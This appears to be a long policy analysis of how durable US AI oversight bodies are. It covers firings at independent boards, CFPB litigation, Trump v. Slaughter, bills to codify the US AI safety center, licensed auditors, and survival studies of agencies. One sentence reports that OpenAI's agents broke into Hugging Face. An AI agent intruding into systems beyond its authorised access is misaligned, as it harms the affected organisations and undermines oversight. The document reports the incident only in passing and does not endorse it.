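In October 2025 the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court ruled in the Federal Trade Commission case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The appeal was still undecided on 13 November 2026, when the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, published James's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026).

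The statute gave Felten and LeBlanc a reason to sue, but they got no final ruling while both could still serve, so a victory may now come too late to restore the quorum. Felten's term had already expired, and the law would have let him stay until 29 January 2026 at the latest. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but his return would make a difference only if the board had at least two other members.

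### The consumer bureau: duties that courts could enforce

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, after the financial crash, to regulate products such as mortgages and credit cards. The Federal Reserve funds the bureau, so it does not depend on a yearly appropriation as the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did.

In February 2025 Trump put Russell Vought, the head of OMB, in temporary charge of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Vought ordered staff to stop nearly all their work, closed the headquarters and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no more money for the time being. In April the bureau tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its 1,700 employees.

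#### Layoffs

The employees' union and several consumer groups had already sued. On 28 March 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson temporarily barred mass dismissals, finding that officials were trying to close an agency that only Congress could abolish. The 2010 law gives the bureau specific duties, such as handling consumer complaints, and it cannot do them without staff.

This protection nearly failed on appeal in August 2025, when two of three appeals judges ruled for the government. They held that employees had to take complaints about lost jobs through the civil service system, and that the other plaintiffs had not identified a single final decision that a court could review. On this view, officials could dismantle an agency through many small decisions without giving a court a clear occasion to stop them.

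The full D.C. Circuit (2025) set that judgment aside in December and agreed to rehear the case, leaving the restrictions on layoffs in force. In June 2026 it returned the case to Jackson and refused to let the administration carry out a revised plan immediately, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026).

Reuters says the revised plan would have cut about two-thirds of the CFPB's workforce, while Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* puts the cut at about half of the remaining workforce. The figures are consistent if Reuters counted from the original 1,700 employees, since cutting two-thirds of 1,700 leaves about 570, as does cutting half of 1,140.

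#### Money

The 2010 law funds the bureau from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", and the funding dispute was over what that phrase meant. The Federal Reserve had been losing money since 2022, and the Justice Department argued in November 2025 that without a profit there were no earnings to draw on. The bureau's defenders replied that "earnings" meant income before expenses.

Jackson rejected the government's reading in December 2025, and Vought requested $145 million the next month. In September 2026 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the bureau's head cannot refuse to replenish its funds (Law360, *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*). The judge found the attempted cutoff both unlawful and unconstitutional. Two other judges had ruled similarly (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*).

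Congress could still lawfully cut the bureau's funding limit, and did so in a July 2025 budget law. The law lowered the most the bureau can request from 12% to 6.5% of a measure of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses, or from $823 million to about $446 million on 2025 figures. The Senate can pass such budget laws by a simple majority, so permanent funding is safer from a president than from a Congress that the president's party controls.

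#### What the courts could not protect

The judges kept the bureau open but could not make its leaders enforce the law vigorously. In 2025 it dropped a case accusing the bank Capital One of cheating customers out of more than $2 billion in interest, and withdrew 67 guidance documents. In May 2026 it announced it would move all staff to Washington, which Reuters said was likely to make many resign.

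An AI law could leave its testing body similar freedom. If Congress told the body to "monitor the risks of advanced models", its leaders could do very little and still argue that they had complied. A duty to run a named test on every new frontier model and publish the score within 60 days would be easier to enforce, because a judge could see whether the body had done it.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board: no statute of its own

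Biden called for the Cyber Safety Review Board in a May 2021 executive order. Its members, a mix of officials and private experts, investigated major hacks much as crash investigators study plane accidents. In April 2024 they concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into the email accounts of senior US officials.

On 20 January 2025 the acting secretary of homeland security ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, including this board's. The members were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. Trump did not revoke the order behind the board. He did not need to, because the members had no terms set by statute and no law required anyone to finish the investigation. The Biden administration had asked Congress to write the board into law and give it the power to demand evidence, but Congress had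 not done so.

The privacy board's stronger legal position helped it little in practice. It and the Cyber Safety Review Board both lost most of their members within days of the inauguration, and the privacy board's lawsuit gave it a quorum for only 41 days. The Cyber Safety Review Board may even be easier to revive, because a secretary could appoint new members quickly, while new members of the privacy board need Senate confirmation.

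### *Trump v. Slaughter* and directors protected from removal

Congress has often tried to protect regulators from political pressure by letting the president remove their leaders only for a good reason, such as neglecting their duties. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down this protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. On 29 June 2026 it struck down the same protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection laws.

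Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without giving a reason that the law allowed. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices upheld the dismissal and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect commissioners from being removed without such a reason. They reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to remove the people who use it.

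The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists activities the Supreme Court majority counted as executive, including making binding rules for private parties, deciding cases within an agency and suing in the government's name. Dozens of other agencies have similar removal protections, which now appear unlikely to survive. In October, the Court declined to hear an appeal by a dismissed member of the National Labor Relations Board, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter*.

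The Federal Reserve is an exception. In a separate decision the same day, the Court ruled against Trump's attempt to dismiss one of the Fed's governors. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes that decision as a narrow one about the governor's right to argue her case. The Congressional Research Service reads it more broadly, as upholding the governors' protection from removal because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". An AI agency founded in the 2020s would have no comparable history.

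In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor accused the majority of unsettling more than a century of law and failing to explain why only the Federal Reserve should be exempt. She also predicted "chaos" in the lower courts, which are still working out the ruling's limits. In November 2026, the D.C. Circuit considered removals at two little-known boards (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*).

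#### How different AI bodies would fare

The effect on an AI body depends on its powers and on who appoints its leaders:

- A federal commission that licensed models, wrote binding safety rules or fined developers would clearly use executive power. A court would almost certainly strike down its members' protection.
- A federal body that only tested models with developers' consent is a harder case, because the Court did not define the limits of executive power. Congress would at least have to write the protection explicitly, which it failed to do for the privacy board. Even then, the protection might not survive.
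- A director appointed by the commerce secretary would probably be an "inferior officer", someone who works under a superior whom the president appoints. The Court left open whether Congress can protect such officers. A case about two immigration judges may help to settle this. The full Federal Circuit, another appeals court, agreed to hear it in June, according to Law360's *Full Fed. Circ. To Hear Immigration Judges' Firing Challenge*, and CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* expected a hearing in the autumn.
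- An office inside Congress, like OTA or GAO, would be outside the president's control. The justices accepted that Congress can create independent agencies to help with its own work. Such an office could publish test results but could not punish a developer, and Congress could close it by ending its funding.
- A state office, such as New York's, is unaffected, because the ruling concerns the powers of the US president.

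A removal clause would not have reliably protected the director whom the White House pushed out of the US center after four days. It might still have helped, because an administration that ignored it would have had to defend its decision in court.

#### What Congress can still require

The Congressional Research Service lists several ways for Congress to limit a president's influence over an agency after *Slaughter*. Congress can require Senate confirmation for the agency's leaders, set procedures the agency must follow, require a quorum, or require more than a simple majority for important decisions. On a commission split between the parties, a supermajority requirement could give the minority a veto.

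Quorum and voting rules work best against a president who wants the agency to do something new, but they don't stop one who wants it to do nothing and can even make that easier, as the removals from the privacy board showed. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring votes for new rules and penalties but letting career staff run routine tests and publish the results without a vote. It could also write developers' duty to report into the statute itself, so that the duty continued even if every seat were empty.

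Congress could also write an AI statute that gives the agency less power to begin with, though the agency could then do less about a dangerous model. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Congress might never have given agencies such broad powers if it had known that presidents would control them. Taking those powers back is difficult because a president would probably veto the attempt.

Someone must also have standing, the right to sue because a breach of the law has harmed them. The removed privacy board members and the consumer bureau's employees had lost, or stood to lose, their jobs. If an AI body kept its staff but stopped publishing test results, it would be less obvious who could sue, and developers would have little reason to. In 1998 the Supreme Court let voters sue over information that a campaign finance law entitled them to see. A statute that gave the public a right to AI test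 results by a fixed date might support a similar case, although under later rulings plaintiffs would probably have to show that the missing results had caused them concrete harm.

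## Bills to give the US centre a basis in law

Members of both parties have proposed bills since 2024 to give the US centre a basis in law, but none had passed into law by early December 2026. The bills would make the centre harder to close, but they would have prevented few of the upheavals of 2025 and 2026 because they leave the commerce secretary or the director free to make most of the same decisions.

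### Where each bill stands

- The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) revives a bill that the Senate Commerce Committee approved by voice vote in 2024 and that expired with that Congress. Two Democrats, Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper, and two Republicans, Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn, introduced the new version on 26 February, according to MeriTalk.
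- The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) is a broad package that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, put forward in April. The House science committee later advanced a narrower bill on the center instead.
- The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is the discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June. Transformer reported in July that its pre-emption clause had "all but killed its chances" in this Congress, and that the sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.
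- The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) is one of those parts. Obernolte introduced it on 18 June, and the science committee approved it a week later, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The vote was unanimous. The full House still has to vote on it.
- The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains a revised version of the draft's rules for developers. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July. By September it had gone no further than referral to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

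All of these bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. In September, ten House members from both parties asked House leaders to act quickly on dozens of AI bills that committees had already approved. They argued that voluntary reporting by companies was not enough after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* (Camden, 2026) lists four bills as their priorities, and the bill on the centre is not among them.

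The yearly defense authorization bill may be the best remaining way to codify the center. Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 as part of a defense bill, and three of the four codification texts would amend that act. By mid-October, the House had passed its defense bill for 2027 and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). It is unclear whether either version covers the center, or whether the 2027 spending bills would raise the center's funding above $10 million.

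The November elections changed who can bring a bill to a vote, though any new law will still need Trump's agreement. If the senior Democrats become committee chairs, Cantwell, a sponsor of the Senate bill, will lead Senate Commerce, and Zoe Lofgren, who tried in June to amend the House bill's funding, will lead the House science committee.

A bill that only codifies the center is probably more likely to pass than one that also overrides state laws. Democrats and Republicans on the science committee all voted for Obernolte's bill, whereas House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours. The president's science adviser has also supported codifying the center.

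### How the four texts compare

The table omits the FRONTIER Act because the Act would not give the center a basis in law. The last column uses the committee bill's text of 16 June, which the committee later amended.

| | Future of AI Innovation Act | American Leadership in AI Act | Great American AI Act draft | AI Security and Innovation Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | NIST | NIST | Commerce, with no mention of NIST as its home | NIST |
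| Who leads it | NIST's director sets it up; no separate director | NIST's director or a designee | A director whom the commerce secretary appoints | Same, with the secretary acting through an under secretary |
| Testing AI systems | Required, using public or voluntarily provided information | Optional | Required, for US and foreign systems | Required, for US and foreign adversaries' systems |
| Publishing test results | Optional, in aggregate | No provision | Required only for summaries of outside audits | Optional |
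| Yearly report to Congress | Only on its outside consortium's contributions | Budget, goals and metrics | Also covers competition and emerging abilities | Same as the draft on these points |
| Money authorized for the center | None in its section | $10 million for 2027 | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees | $20 million a year for 2027–2032 |
| Special hiring power for experts | Expanded | NIST's current power extended by two years | No limit on numbers | Up to 15 experts |
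| End date | None | After 6 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |

The special hiring power lets the government bypass the usual civil service rules and pay experts as much as the vice president earns. This matters because the centre competes with AI companies for staff. The limit of 15 in the committee bill applies only to these experts, and the centre could hire other people in the normal way.

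The texts differ widely in how much work they assign. The committee bill lists eight duties, the Senate bill 17 and the June draft 27. Some duties have little to do with testing models. For example, the Senate bill and the June draft both include listing the occupations that should get priority for AI training. A director with a small budget could spend most of it on such tasks and still obey the law.

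#### The dispute over $20 million

The committee bill would double the center's regular funding if Congress appropriated the full amount, but the total would still be less than a quarter of the UK institute's budget. Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the limit on experts.

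Accounts differ on the reason. Obernolte told the committee that nobody could yet know how much money the center needed. Transformer's sources blamed a procedural rule that stops bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was then $20 million for the center. Both explanations may be true. Brian Babin, the Science Committee's Republican chairman, said he supported a higher figure but didn't want to endanger the bill's progress.

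The House Science Committee's record shows that Lofgren also withdrew an amendment on funding and the repayment of loans. Part of any funding increase might go toward repaying the center's loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. The committee did expand the center's work to include research on how to explain what models do and tracking the use of AI to carry out AI research by itself, but it provided no more money for either.

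### Would the bills have prevented the events of 2025 and 2026?

#### The change of mission

The Senate bill and the June draft would have protected only one of the subjects that the center dropped in June 2025, the labeling of AI-made content. Both require the center to develop tools for such labeling. None of the four texts lists discrimination among the center's duties.

Lieu's bill would have kept safety in the center's mission by naming "safety" among its purposes and requiring support for research on safety risks. But the bill lists evaluating models only among the activities the center's work "may include", so the center could have stopped testing and left safety research to others.

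The committee bill would mostly put the 2025 mission into law. It concentrates on security, misuse, and comparisons with foreign adversaries, but its general aim is to "measure risks related to artificial intelligence systems, including national security risks". The word "including" would allow a later director to study other risks.

The committee bill would limit a change of emphasis more firmly by requiring the center to evaluate frontier systems from the United States as well as from foreign adversaries, so it could not lawfully test only Chinese models. But the bill sets no minimum number of tests and no deadline. The center would also define "covered frontier systems" and could narrow the definition whenever its director saw fit.

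All four texts also specify the center's name, and none uses the current one. If any of them had been law, Trump's "super intelligence" order could not have formally renamed the center, because the order applies only as far as the law allows. Officials could still have used the new name informally, as they do when they call the Defense Department the Department of War.

#### The removal of a director

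None of the bills would have kept Collin Burns, the director whom the White House pushed out after four days, in the job. The committee bill and the June draft give the director no fixed term and no protection from removal, and they do not require the secretary to explain a dismissal to Congress. The committee bill requires a director who "has the experience and is qualified" to do the job, but the reported objection to Burns was his ties to Anthropic.

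Both texts give the secretary about three months to appoint the first director but set no deadline for replacing one who leaves. The center's lack of a permanent head since July 2026 would therefore have been lawful under either text.

Lieu's bill would have NIST's director lead the center unless the director chose someone else. This is close to the current arrangement, in which NIST director Arvind Raman also runs the center. A Senate-confirmed leader may have more standing in disputes with the White House, but one who also runs NIST has less time for AI.

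#### The halt to public reports

Under a paragraph of the committee bill headed "Optional publication", the director "may" release an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate", so officials could have stopped the public reports in June 2026 without breaking the law. The bill gives this choice to the director, who would therefore have a better argument for ignoring an informal instruction. But the secretary could dismiss a director who did so.

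The bill might even reduce what the center can publish. It bars the center from releasing information from a developer without the developer's consent. A company that supplied a model for testing could argue that the test results count as its information, and withhold consent if the results were embarrassing.

The Senate bill allows the center to release only aggregated information that does not identify companies. The June draft requires aggregated "periodic reports" on the findings of outside auditors but does not specify how often. Neither would give the public a yearly score for each model.

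Lieu's bill has the most useful clause on suppressed research, although it doesn't mention publishing evaluations. It requires staff to follow scientific integrity policies under the America COMPETES Act of 2007, which are meant to stop officials from suppressing or distorting federal research, and it requires a confidential and anonymous way to report violations. NIST's own staff probably come under these policies already, so the clause would mainly help outside researchers and companies that work with the center. A complaint might have exposed the June instruction, but nothing in the bill would have forced officials to release the reports.

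The yearly reports to Congress would provide some protection against silence. Under the committee bill and the June draft, a report is due within 90 days of the president's budget and must describe emerging abilities that affect national security. If the president sends a budget on 1 February 2027, the report is due by 2 May. Committees would notice if it did not arrive. But 2 May is almost 11 months after the reported halt, and the report need not include results for any particular model.

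#### Informal reporting to the White House

The November 2026 ABC News story described center officials reporting informally to a White House office. None of the bills forbids this, but the committee bill and the June draft would create an official channel by requiring the White House to include the director in "any interagency process" it convenes on AI policy. The director could also send assessments "directly" to the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

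These provisions would increase the center's influence more than its independence. Transformer describes the decision to restrict Anthropic's models as the result of a struggle among officials and business leaders with access to Trump. A right to attend meetings would help the center less when the important decisions are made elsewhere.

Both texts also require the yearly report to Congress to cover the director's consultations with other agencies, including the Office of Science and Technology Policy. This could reveal some White House contacts, but a short summary that listed the offices and not their requests would satisfy the requirement. A duty to record White House requests about particular evaluations and give the record to Congress would work better, but none of the bills contains one.

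### Moving the center out of NIST

The June draft would have the commerce secretary set up the center but would not require placing it inside NIST. A center outside NIST would be closer to the secretary, who can get the attention of other senior officials more easily than a small NIST office can. But it would lose whatever protection NIST's reputation provides, and there would be fewer career scientists between its staff and political appointees.

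The committee bill leaves the center where it is. It allows but does not require the secretary to study whether to move the center to another Commerce agency or make it an agency of its own, and whether it needs more money or authority. If the secretary does the study, Congress must receive it within 30 days.

Some members of the science committee have discussed moving the center to another department altogether, two people familiar with the talks told Transformer. Their reason is that Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding faults in American companies' products. They have considered three departments:

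- Energy, which has national security laboratories and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies
- Defense, which knows about military uses
- State, which conducts diplomacy

Of these, the Energy Department is the most plausible place for testing, because it already handles classified work on nuclear weapons and has powerful computers. But a center there might keep more of its results secret. A move would also interrupt work while officials transferred staff and renegotiated agreements with developers, and some specialists might leave. Transformer did not expect a move soon.

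### Licensing private auditors

The June draft would also have given the center a role closer to a regulator's. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the center's director would license "independent verification organizations", private auditors that large developers would have to hire. The center would set the auditors' qualifications, review their findings and refer violations to the attorney general. It could charge auditors and large developers fees and spend the money "without further appropriation", so a hostile Congress could not cut off all its funds through the yearly spending bills. But the section on the center, including its power to charge fees, would expire after three years.

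Companies objected to what one critic in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called an "aggressive auditing regime". The revised plan in the FRONTIER Act requires licensed auditors only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Developers below those thresholds may still need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

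The FRONTIER Act also takes the licensing job away from the center and gives it to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. It would work roughly like this:

1. An auditor applies for a license with a plan for its tests and methods, and shows that it is independent of the AI industry.
2. A very large developer hires a licensed auditor to judge whether its precautions against catastrophe are adequate.
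3. After receiving the auditor's report, the developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any problems, and the auditor gives an opinion on that response.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.
5. If the auditor finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, it must tell the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the model, at first for up to 45 days.

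Publication would depend much less on the government than it does at the center, because the duty to publish falls on the developer. An instruction to federal staff to stop publishing would not affect that duty. State attorneys general who opted in could also sue a noncompliant developer for up to $1 million per day, which would make it harder for an administration to end the duty just by declining to enforce it, as Commerce did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

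*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents these duties as a single national standard. The bill would override state rules on the same subjects, so if a later Congress repealed it, developers might have no federal or state reports to file until states could enforce their laws again.

#### Flexible methods or comparable results?

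Supporters value the bill's flexibility. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation praises it for licensing auditors "instead of baking detailed technical standards into law". Fathom argues that competing auditors can improve their methods as the science advances, and that the government can revoke the license of any auditor whose work proves inadequate.

The drawback is that different auditors' results may not be comparable. Suppose one auditor finds a developer's precautions adequate in 2028 and another, using different tests, finds them adequate in 2029. The second may have applied a lower standard, and the public could not easily tell. Developers also choose and pay their auditors, so they have a reason to prefer lenient ones. The threat of losing a license reduces this problem only if the under secretary is willing to revoke licenses. The bill lets the under secretary include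 a test that every auditor must run in the minimum rules for assessments, but does not require it.

The bill also makes its coverage easier to narrow than to widen. The under secretary "may by regulation increase" the threshold for computing power or for a developer's size, but has no power to lower either. Congress would have to pass a new law to lower the compute threshold as training methods improve.

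If Congress passed both the committee bill and the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have two AI offices. The center would have testing experts but no power over companies. That power would belong to the under secretary, who would need similar experts to judge auditors' work. Relying on the center's tests could give them more weight than they have now, while building a separate staff would mean competing with the center for the same few specialists.

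### Is codification worth having without authority?

Supporters of the committee bill say codification would make it harder for a hostile administration to close the center, and that the added security might attract better staff, according to Transformer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that the center could do much the same work as now, but "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more."

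Skeptics reply that closure is not the center's main problem. Transformer points out that neither AI companies nor other federal agencies have to listen to it. Under the committee bill, cooperation would remain voluntary, and the director would be given no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". The bill would also bar governments at every level from regulating developers using information those developers gave the center. If the center learned of a serious flaw from a developer, a regulator might have to find independent evidence before acting.

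That last restriction has a purpose, since developers might share less without it. The stronger objection is that Congress could pass a weak bill and then feel less pressure to pass a better one. But Bullock expects policy to go through long quiet periods, followed by bursts of activity after something frightening happens. In such a burst, Congress could add powers to an existing statute faster than it could design a new body, though it could also do so hastily and badly.

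The center could go unfunded even if a statute establishes it. The Office of Technology Assessment has remained in law without funding since 1995, and Lieu's bill requires the center's creation only "subject to the availability of appropriations". The other bills lack that condition, but none guarantees an appropriation.

The end dates also weaken the protection against a future president. If Congress passed the committee bill in January 2027, the center's legal basis would expire in January 2032, three years into the next presidential term. Under the June draft, it would expire in January 2030, one year into that term. The center could continue by executive decision after either date, as it does today. But a president who wanted to close it would no longer need Congress to repeal the law, and could veto an extension.

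## Research on how long orders and agencies last, and the case for easy repeal

The AI bodies and rules of 2023 are too few and too recent to show how long such bodies and rules usually last. Political scientists have studied longer records, covering hundreds of US agencies, about 6,500 executive orders and several groups of British public bodies. They found that US agencies close more often than most people assume, and that agencies with a basis in statute close about half as often as the rest. Most executive orders are never revoked, but Trump has revoked most of Biden's.

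### How survival analysis works

Most of these studies use survival analysis, which medical researchers also use to study how long patients live. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, which for an agency is the chance that it closes in a given year if it is still open when the year begins. If the hazard rate stays constant at *h*, the chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, counted 251 closures in 6,550 agency-years (one agency-year is one agency open for one year), an average risk of about 3.8% a year. An agency with this risk has a 73% chance (0.962^8) of lasting eight years, or two presidential terms.

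Many agencies are still open when a study ends, so their full lifespans are unknown. Survival analysis counts the years in which researchers observed each agency, without assuming when it will close. Treating the open agencies as if they closed on the study's last day would understate how long agencies last, and leaving them out would limit the study to agencies that had already closed.

### Do US agencies die?

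Herbert Kaufman argued in 1976 that government agencies rarely close. By Lewis's account, Kaufman looked at 421 agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973 and found that only 27 had closed. Lewis objected that this method misses every agency founded after 1923 and closed before 1973, so it makes agencies look more durable than they are. Kaufman also studied only agencies inside executive departments.

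Lewis instead followed 426 agencies founded between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had closed, which is 59%, although the article gives 62%. These conditions changed the risk:

- Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action.
- A president from a different party than the founding president raised the risk by about 67%.
- The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress.
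- A switch from full control by one party to full control by the other raised the risk by 236%.

For example, suppose that an agency created by a cabinet secretary has a 4% risk of closing each year while the founding president's party holds the White House. This assumption is roughly consistent with the 3.8% average. Lewis's estimates then give these results:

| Origin of the agency | Party in the White House | Yearly risk | Chance of lasting eight years |
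|---|---|---|---|
| Executive decision | Founder's | 4% | 72% |
| Executive decision | Other | 6.7% | 57% |
| Statute | Founder's | 2% | 85% |
| Statute | Other | 3.3% | 76% |

In this example, an agency with a statute and a hostile president is slightly safer than one with a friendly president and no statute.

Howell and Lewis (2002), in *Agencies by Presidential Design*, studied 425 agencies founded between 1946 and 1995 and found that presidents and their appointees created more than half of them without new legislation. Agencies created by statute lasted 17.6 years on average, those created by a department's order 12.1 years, and those created by executive order 8.8 years. These averages understate the true lifespans because they count agencies still open when the data ended as if they had closed then.

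Howell and Lewis also found that no agency created by an executive or department order gave its political appointees fixed terms. The US center's director, whom the White House pushed out after four days, also had no fixed term.

But broad support, rather than the statute, may keep these agencies open. Congress tends to legislate for agencies that already have such support, and the ones it created had average first budgets of $4.1 billion, about twice those of agencies that presidents created alone. Lewis accounted for party control and for whether an agency had its own line in the budget, but not for its popularity. Codifying an existing AI body would therefore probably reduce its risk of being closed by less than half.

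Statutes do not make programs permanent either. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell 2010) examined every federal domestic program that Congress created between 1971 and 2003. The study found that Congress often ended or restructured these programs, and was more likely to end or cut them when its party makeup differed greatly from that of the Congress that created them.

### How often do presidents revoke orders?

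*To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower, 2017) used survival analysis to study executive orders revoked between 1937 and 2013. The results supported Thrower's theory that an order's lifespan depends partly on its own features and partly on the later political climate. Thrower expected orders to last longer if a president signed them while the other party controlled Congress, because the president would have had to compromise.

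The details of Thrower's results are less certain. In *Executive action that lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky (2024) extended the data to January 2021 and corrected errors, including 65 orders listed as revoked by the wrong president. They also pointed out that Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 mostly obsolete orders in one day in 1986, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data. When they reran the analysis, some effects changed direction depending on which other factors they included. The most reliable finding was that presidents revoke more orders from predecessors they disagree with.

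In the corrected data, presidents had never revoked 74% of orders. An order had about an 11% chance of revocation in the next presidential term, and an opposing party's victory added about 4.5 percentage points. Presidents of the signer's own party made most revocations, and the signers themselves made 29%. Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* also found little difference between handovers with and without a change of party, perhaps because most orders are routine.

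Trump revoked 104 of Biden's 162 orders (64%) in the first year of his second term, according to the Washington Times (2026). *Between Two Fires* reports much lower numbers for earlier transitions: George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's on taking office in 2017. The long-term average is therefore a poor guide to whether the next president will keep an order, especially a prominent one that the other party has promised to repeal.

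#### Orders with effects that last

Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents were less likely to revoke orders whose effects are hard to reverse, such as those that sell land or release secret documents. Presidents revoked 21% of these orders and 30% of the others. A reporting duty is easy to reverse because the information stops when officials stop collecting the reports.

Published reports differ from orders and agencies because a later government cannot make people forget them. The joint American and British test results from late 2024 are still available for comparison, whereas the 2024 compute survey left no public record. A testing body that expects the next government to be hostile therefore has good reason to publish early.

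Orders can also last because they create supporters. *Persistent Unilateral Action*, a mathematical model of presidential policy, explains the success or failure of orders by the power of interest groups. A president's order can strengthen a weak group and soften opposition to a policy. The compute-reporting requirement was unlikely to do this, because outsiders who might have valued the reports could not read them. The US center did gain supporters, including some developers whose models it tested.

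### British and Swedish agencies

In Britain, a change of minister may matter more to an agency's survival than a change of party. James, Petrovsky and colleagues (2015), in *The Politics of Agency Death*, studied British executive agencies, which carry out government work inside departments, from 1989 to 2012. They found that ministers tend to close agencies that earlier ministers created, particularly agencies that get a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than those that met them, and replacement agencies performed no better than the ones they replaced. Agencies that depended less on the government's budget were somewhat less likely to close.

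Other researchers found that changes of party had no effect. Greasley and Hanretty (2016) studied a wider range of British bodies and found that debt and right-wing governments increased the risk of closure. Agencies intended to make regulation more credible lasted longer, as did arm's-length bodies with more formal independence. O'Leary (2015) examined the coalition government's 2010 plan to reduce the number of public bodies. Advisory bodies were five times more likely than others to be listed for abolition or merger, but political turnover made no significant difference.

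The three studies are compatible if a new minister from the same party can threaten an agency as much as one from another party. Labour's technology secretary renamed the UK institute, for example, and a second Labour prime minister moved it. Greasley and Hanretty's results suggest that the institute would have been safer if ministers had kept their 2024 promise to make it an arm's-length body.

Independence can also make an agency less durable by giving a new government a reason to reorganize it. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, which traced Swedish agencies from 1960 to 2014, argues that governments often restructure agencies to remove protections their predecessors put in place.

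### What the studies predict for AI

The studies suggest that the US center's risk of closure rose after January 2025, but that it was still likely to survive. It faced a president from the other party and a Congress controlled by the president's party. Multiplying Lewis's two estimates gives about 3.3 times the earlier risk. If the earlier risk was 4% a year, the new risk would be about 13%, and the center would still have had roughly a three in four chance of lasting two years. Its survival so far is therefore weak evidence that it is secure.

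Young bodies may also face their highest risk of closure in later years. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that politicians take time to learn how well an agency works before closing it, because closure is costly and hard to reverse. On this view, a few quiet years may only mean that politicians have not yet decided whether to keep the body.

Most past executive orders survived the next presidential term, even under an opposing president, so a forecast based on the historical average would have wrongly predicted that Executive Order 14110 would survive. The 2024 Republican platform, which promised to repeal the order, would have been a better predictor.

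The studies also measure only part of what matters here. Lewis counted an agency as closed only if it shut down completely or changed all three of its name, location and functions. By this standard the US center has survived, because it is still at NIST. The UK institute is harder to classify, because it has a new name and a narrower remit and has moved to the Cabinet Office, but its testers still do much the same work. Such a study might have left out both bodies, because Lewis excluded offices too small to be listed in the government's official manual.

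None of these studies measures whether an agency stopped publishing. A study using their methods would therefore record no change at the US center in June 2026, when officials reportedly told it to pause its public reports.

Lewis's political measures are crude too. He counted the House as hostile to an agency if a different party had controlled the House when the agency began. Republicans held the House when the US center opened in 2023, so the incoming Democratic House would count as hostile to a body that a Democratic administration founded.

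### The case for easy repeal

Easy repeal lets elections change policy, though people who worry about AI may wish that Biden's order had been harder to revoke. As Lowande and Poznansky note, voters can see which president is responsible for an order, replace that president and expect quick changes. Trump kept his party's promise when he revoked Biden's order. Probably few people based their vote on AI, but the same is true of most policies, and it does not give one president the right to settle them for the next.

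Protections for individual agencies can accumulate. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, warned that if the agencies most protected from presidents also last longest, presidents will find it increasingly hard to manage the government. This may matter for AI if a president needs several agencies to respond quickly to a dangerous model.

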